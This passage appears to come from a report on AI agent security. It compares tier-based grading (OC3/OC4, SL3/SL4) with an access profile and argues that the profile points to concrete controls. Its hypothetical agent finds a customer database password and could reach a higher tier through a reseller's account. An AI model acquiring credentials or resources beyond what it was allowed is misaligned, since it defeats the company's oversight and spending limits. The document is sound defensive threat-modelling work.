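| Method | What the company records | Defence that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Starting grade | OC3, for its access as an insider | all of SL3, including searches of the premises for intruders |
| Updated grade | still OC3 after the agent finds the customer database password | no change of level, but the alert identifies a password to cancel |
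| Profile without a tier | write access to code, 5 instances, $8,000 of computing | human review before code goes live, a cap on helpers, a spending limit |
| Highest reachable tier | OC4 by budget within 90 days, with a 10% threshold | SL4, if the company reads only the tier |

The profile does best here because each line suggests a control. It doesn't show which control to add first, but the calculation behind the highest reachable tier can help the company decide. If the company made the billing password twice as hard to find, the agent would still have a 13% chance of reaching OC4 in 90 days, and its grade wouldn't change. Moving the reseller's account out of the agent's reach would remove the only route to OC4 in the example. This second measure might take an afternoon, and the company could identify it without knowing what SL4 requires.
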